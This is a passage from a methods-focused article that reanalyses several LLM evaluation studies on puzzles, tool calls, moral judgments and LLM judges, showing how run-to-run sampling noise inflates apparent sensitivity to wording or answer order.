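### Six models that solved each puzzle twice

Jiang and Zhai's comparison is cleaner because they measured noise and flips on the same puzzles with the same statistic. The puzzles are about who stands in front of whom in a line of 4 to 1,024 people. The reworded version turns some statements around, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles the order of the statements. They used the providers' default settings, with a temperature of 1.0 for the GPT models and 0.6 for the Qwen models.

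Six models each received the original version of 1,800 puzzles twice and the reworded version once. The last column of the table shows the disagreement between answers to the two identical prompts, divided by the disagreement between answers to the original and reworded versions.

| Model | Disagreement, same prompt twice | Disagreement, original and rewording | Difference, in points | Share already present without rewording |
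|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.6% | 12.1% | 8.5 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 7.9 | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 16.4% | 27.5% | 11.1 | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.9% | 32.9% | 8.0 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.0% | 27.9% | 5.9 | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 42.7% | 7.5 | 82% |

Qwen3.5-9B looks three and a half times as sensitive to wording as GPT-4.1 when judged by raw flips, but slightly less sensitive after subtracting self-disagreement. For three of the six models, self-disagreement accounts for at least three-quarters of the apparent inconsistency.

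Jiang and Zhai repeated only the original prompts, so they don't attribute the whole difference to the rewording, and they warn against ranking the models by that difference.

No repeats are available for the reworded puzzles, but GPT-4.1's published accuracy limits how often it can disagree with itself on yes-or-no questions. For a given average accuracy, self-disagreement is highest when all the puzzles are equally hard. Calculated for each puzzle size, this limit means that GPT-4.1 can disagree with itself on at most about 16% of the reworded puzzles. Its average self-disagreement across the original and reworded puzzles is then at most 9.8%, so at least 2.3 of the 12.1 points must come from the rewording. For the other five models, the same calculation gives a lower limit below 1.5 points, which is too close to zero to rule out noise.

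Another experiment strengthens the evidence about GPT-4.1. The model's agreement with its original answers was 96.4% when Jiang and Zhai repeated the identical prompt and 92.6% when they only shuffled the statements. Agreement was 91.3% when a quarter of the statements were reworded and their order was unchanged, and 80.2% when all of them were reworded. Using accuracy in the same way shows that rewording every statement added at least 4 or 5 points of disagreement.

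### When a steadier model looks more sensitive

Jiang and Zhai also trained Qwen3.5-9B by rewarding correct answers to puzzles that used other relations, such as "older than". They then tested it on the "in front of" puzzles, which it had not seen in training.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Disagreement, same prompt twice | Disagreement, original and rewording | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.2% | 42.7% | 7.5 |
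| After training | 6.3% | 26.7% | 20.4 |

After training, raw disagreement fell by more than a third, while the part beyond self-disagreement nearly tripled. A second training run with different random draws gave a difference of 21.9 points. Before training, the model was so close to guessing that rewording could do little to change its answers. Training made its answers far more consistent when the wording stayed the same, but they often changed when the wording did.

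Both columns are useful. Someone who relies on the trained model will see fewer contradictions. A developer who wants to remove the remaining ones should work on how the model responds to changes in wording, because sampling noise now accounts for less than a quarter of them.

More reasoning reduced both kinds of disagreement on these puzzles. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4's answers disagreed 9.7% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 20.8% of the time when it changed. At medium effort, the figures were 1.2% and 1.6%. The small effect of reasoning in the Reddit study is compatible with this result, because working through a puzzle can lead every run to the one correct answer, and a moral dilemma may not have one.

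### A ratio of 58 that shrinks to about 4.5

Most of the earlier examples overstate the effect of wording because they ignore noise. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also overstates it, because it measures noise and the effect of wording on different scales. The audit tested three tool-using models on 150 tasks that require calling the right software function with the right arguments. It ran each model at temperature zero, ten times with the original prompts and five times with each of four harmless variants. One variant only removed extra spaces, and another added a general instruction to use the tools.

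The models' scores hardly changed between variants. Llama 3.1 8B passed 71% to 73% of the tasks, Llama 3.3 70B passed 82%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 80% to 82%. Rerunning the same prompt changed the outcome of only one to four tasks per model. The reported standard deviation from rewording was 11 to 58 times that from rerunning.

But the standard deviation for reruns describes the total score, while the one for rewordings describes individual tasks. Averaging over 150 tasks shrinks a standard deviation by a factor of about 12 (the square root of 150), which alone produces a ratio in the reported range. An appendix gives rerun figures for individual tasks, with a warning that they are not comparable with those for total scores. Squaring the task-level standard deviations gives approximate rates at which a task's outcome changed.

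| Model | Reported ratio | Ratio for individual tasks | Outcomes that differ between reruns | Outcomes that differ between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 4.5 | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 1.7 | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The last three columns are recalculations. They show no sign that wording matters for the larger Llama model. For the other two models, rewording adds a little over 2 percentage points of disagreement, which is only three or four tasks out of 150. Another 150 tasks could easily give a different result.

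Chen and colleagues advise testers to do fewer reruns and try more wordings. This is still reasonable for tool calls at temperature zero, because so few outcomes changed between reruns, but it would be bad advice for moral verdicts at a product's normal temperature. Even in the audit, where total scores were stable, a few tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

### Ten paraphrase pairs

A small test can also miss a real effect. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, with their reasoning mode on and off, and asked each question three times. The scenarios included ten pairs of paraphrases. In each mode, every model gave both paraphrases the same verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs, and Madur describes all five models as highly robust to paraphrasing.

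The same paper states that its intervals extend roughly 20 points either way. Nine matching pairs out of ten are compatible with a true consistency from about 60% to 98%, and ten out of ten with one as low as 72%. To rule out a flip rate of 10% or more, a tester would need at least 29 pairs with no flips. Combining the ten sets of results doesn't solve the problem, because they all use the same ten pairs.

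The few flips may not be due to wording either. The verdict varied between the three identical calls on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went from ten matching pairs to nine when their reasoning was on, but noise could easily cause a change that small.

Madur's comparison of the two modes uses all 100 scenarios, so it has more data. Turning on reasoning changed the majority verdict on 1% of the scenarios for Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen3.5. If three calls disagree on 7% of scenarios, noise can make two majorities differ on at most about 5%. The results for Qwen and DeepSeek are above that limit, though with only 100 scenarios the interval for each extends below it. The 1% for Claude and Gemini is not evidence of an effect.

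Madur also reports that reasoning brought the five models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without it. The average number of model pairs that agreed, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 (p = 0.026). But Madur chose those scenarios because the models had disagreed, and some of that disagreement would probably have disappeared in any second round. On the other 79 scenarios, all five models had agreed, so agreement could only stay the same or fall. Over all 100 scenarios, a standard measure of agreement rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, which is what one would expect if reasoning changed some verdicts in no particular direction. A second round without reasoning would have shown how much agreement on the 21 scenarios rises from repetition alone.

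### Judges that see two answers in both orders

A language model used as a judge should pick the same answer from a pair regardless of the order in which the two are shown. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 650 questions and six answers to each. They gave each judge every pair of answers to a question in both orders and counted the pair as inconsistent if the verdicts differed. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

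On a sample of 1,120 pairs, the rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Feng and colleagues present these figures as evidence of positional bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second. But by their own definition, the measure also includes the judge's randomness, and with one call per order it is a raw flip rate. A judge that picked between two answers by coin toss would be inconsistent half the time without any positional bias. If it chose evenly among three verdicts, including a tie, it would be inconsistent two-thirds of the time. Llama's 76.2% is above both of these rates, so at least part of its inconsistency must be systematic. The other two models' inconsistency could in principle be noise.

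Feng and colleagues argue that sampling noise does not drive their results, partly because the scores stayed nearly the same across temperatures. This doesn't follow, because lowering the temperature can remove noise from some pairs while making a small positional bias decisive in others. Suppose a judge compares two kinds of pairs in equal numbers. For the first kind, it prefers answer A 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% when A comes second. For the second kind, the figures are 55% and 45%.

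| Temperature | Inconsistent, first kind | Inconsistent, second kind | Overall | Part due to noise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 50.5% | 47% | 45 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

The overall rate is almost the same at both temperatures, even though nearly all of the inconsistency is noise at one temperature and none of it is noise at the other. In this example, the rate dips to about 36% in between, so tests at several temperatures would show some change. The dip could be smaller with other mixtures of pairs. A stable rate therefore can't show that the inconsistency is systematic.

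The researchers' other evidence is that the score barely changed over ten complete runs. This isn't convincing by itself either, because each run averages over 9,750 pairs. Even if every pair had an independent 44.4% chance of being inconsistent in each run, the overall rate would vary by only about 0.5 percentage points.

For Qwen3-4B, however, the published variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.15 points, far less than independent random outcomes would produce. Most pairs must therefore have come out the same way in nearly every run. If each run covered all 650 questions and the judge rarely declared a tie, the variance implies that noise added at most about 4 points to the inconsistency rate. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of variance, so the true limit could be three times as high, but positional bias would still account for most of a rate near 44%. For the larger Qwen3-30B,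 the same calculation gives a limit of 13 points.
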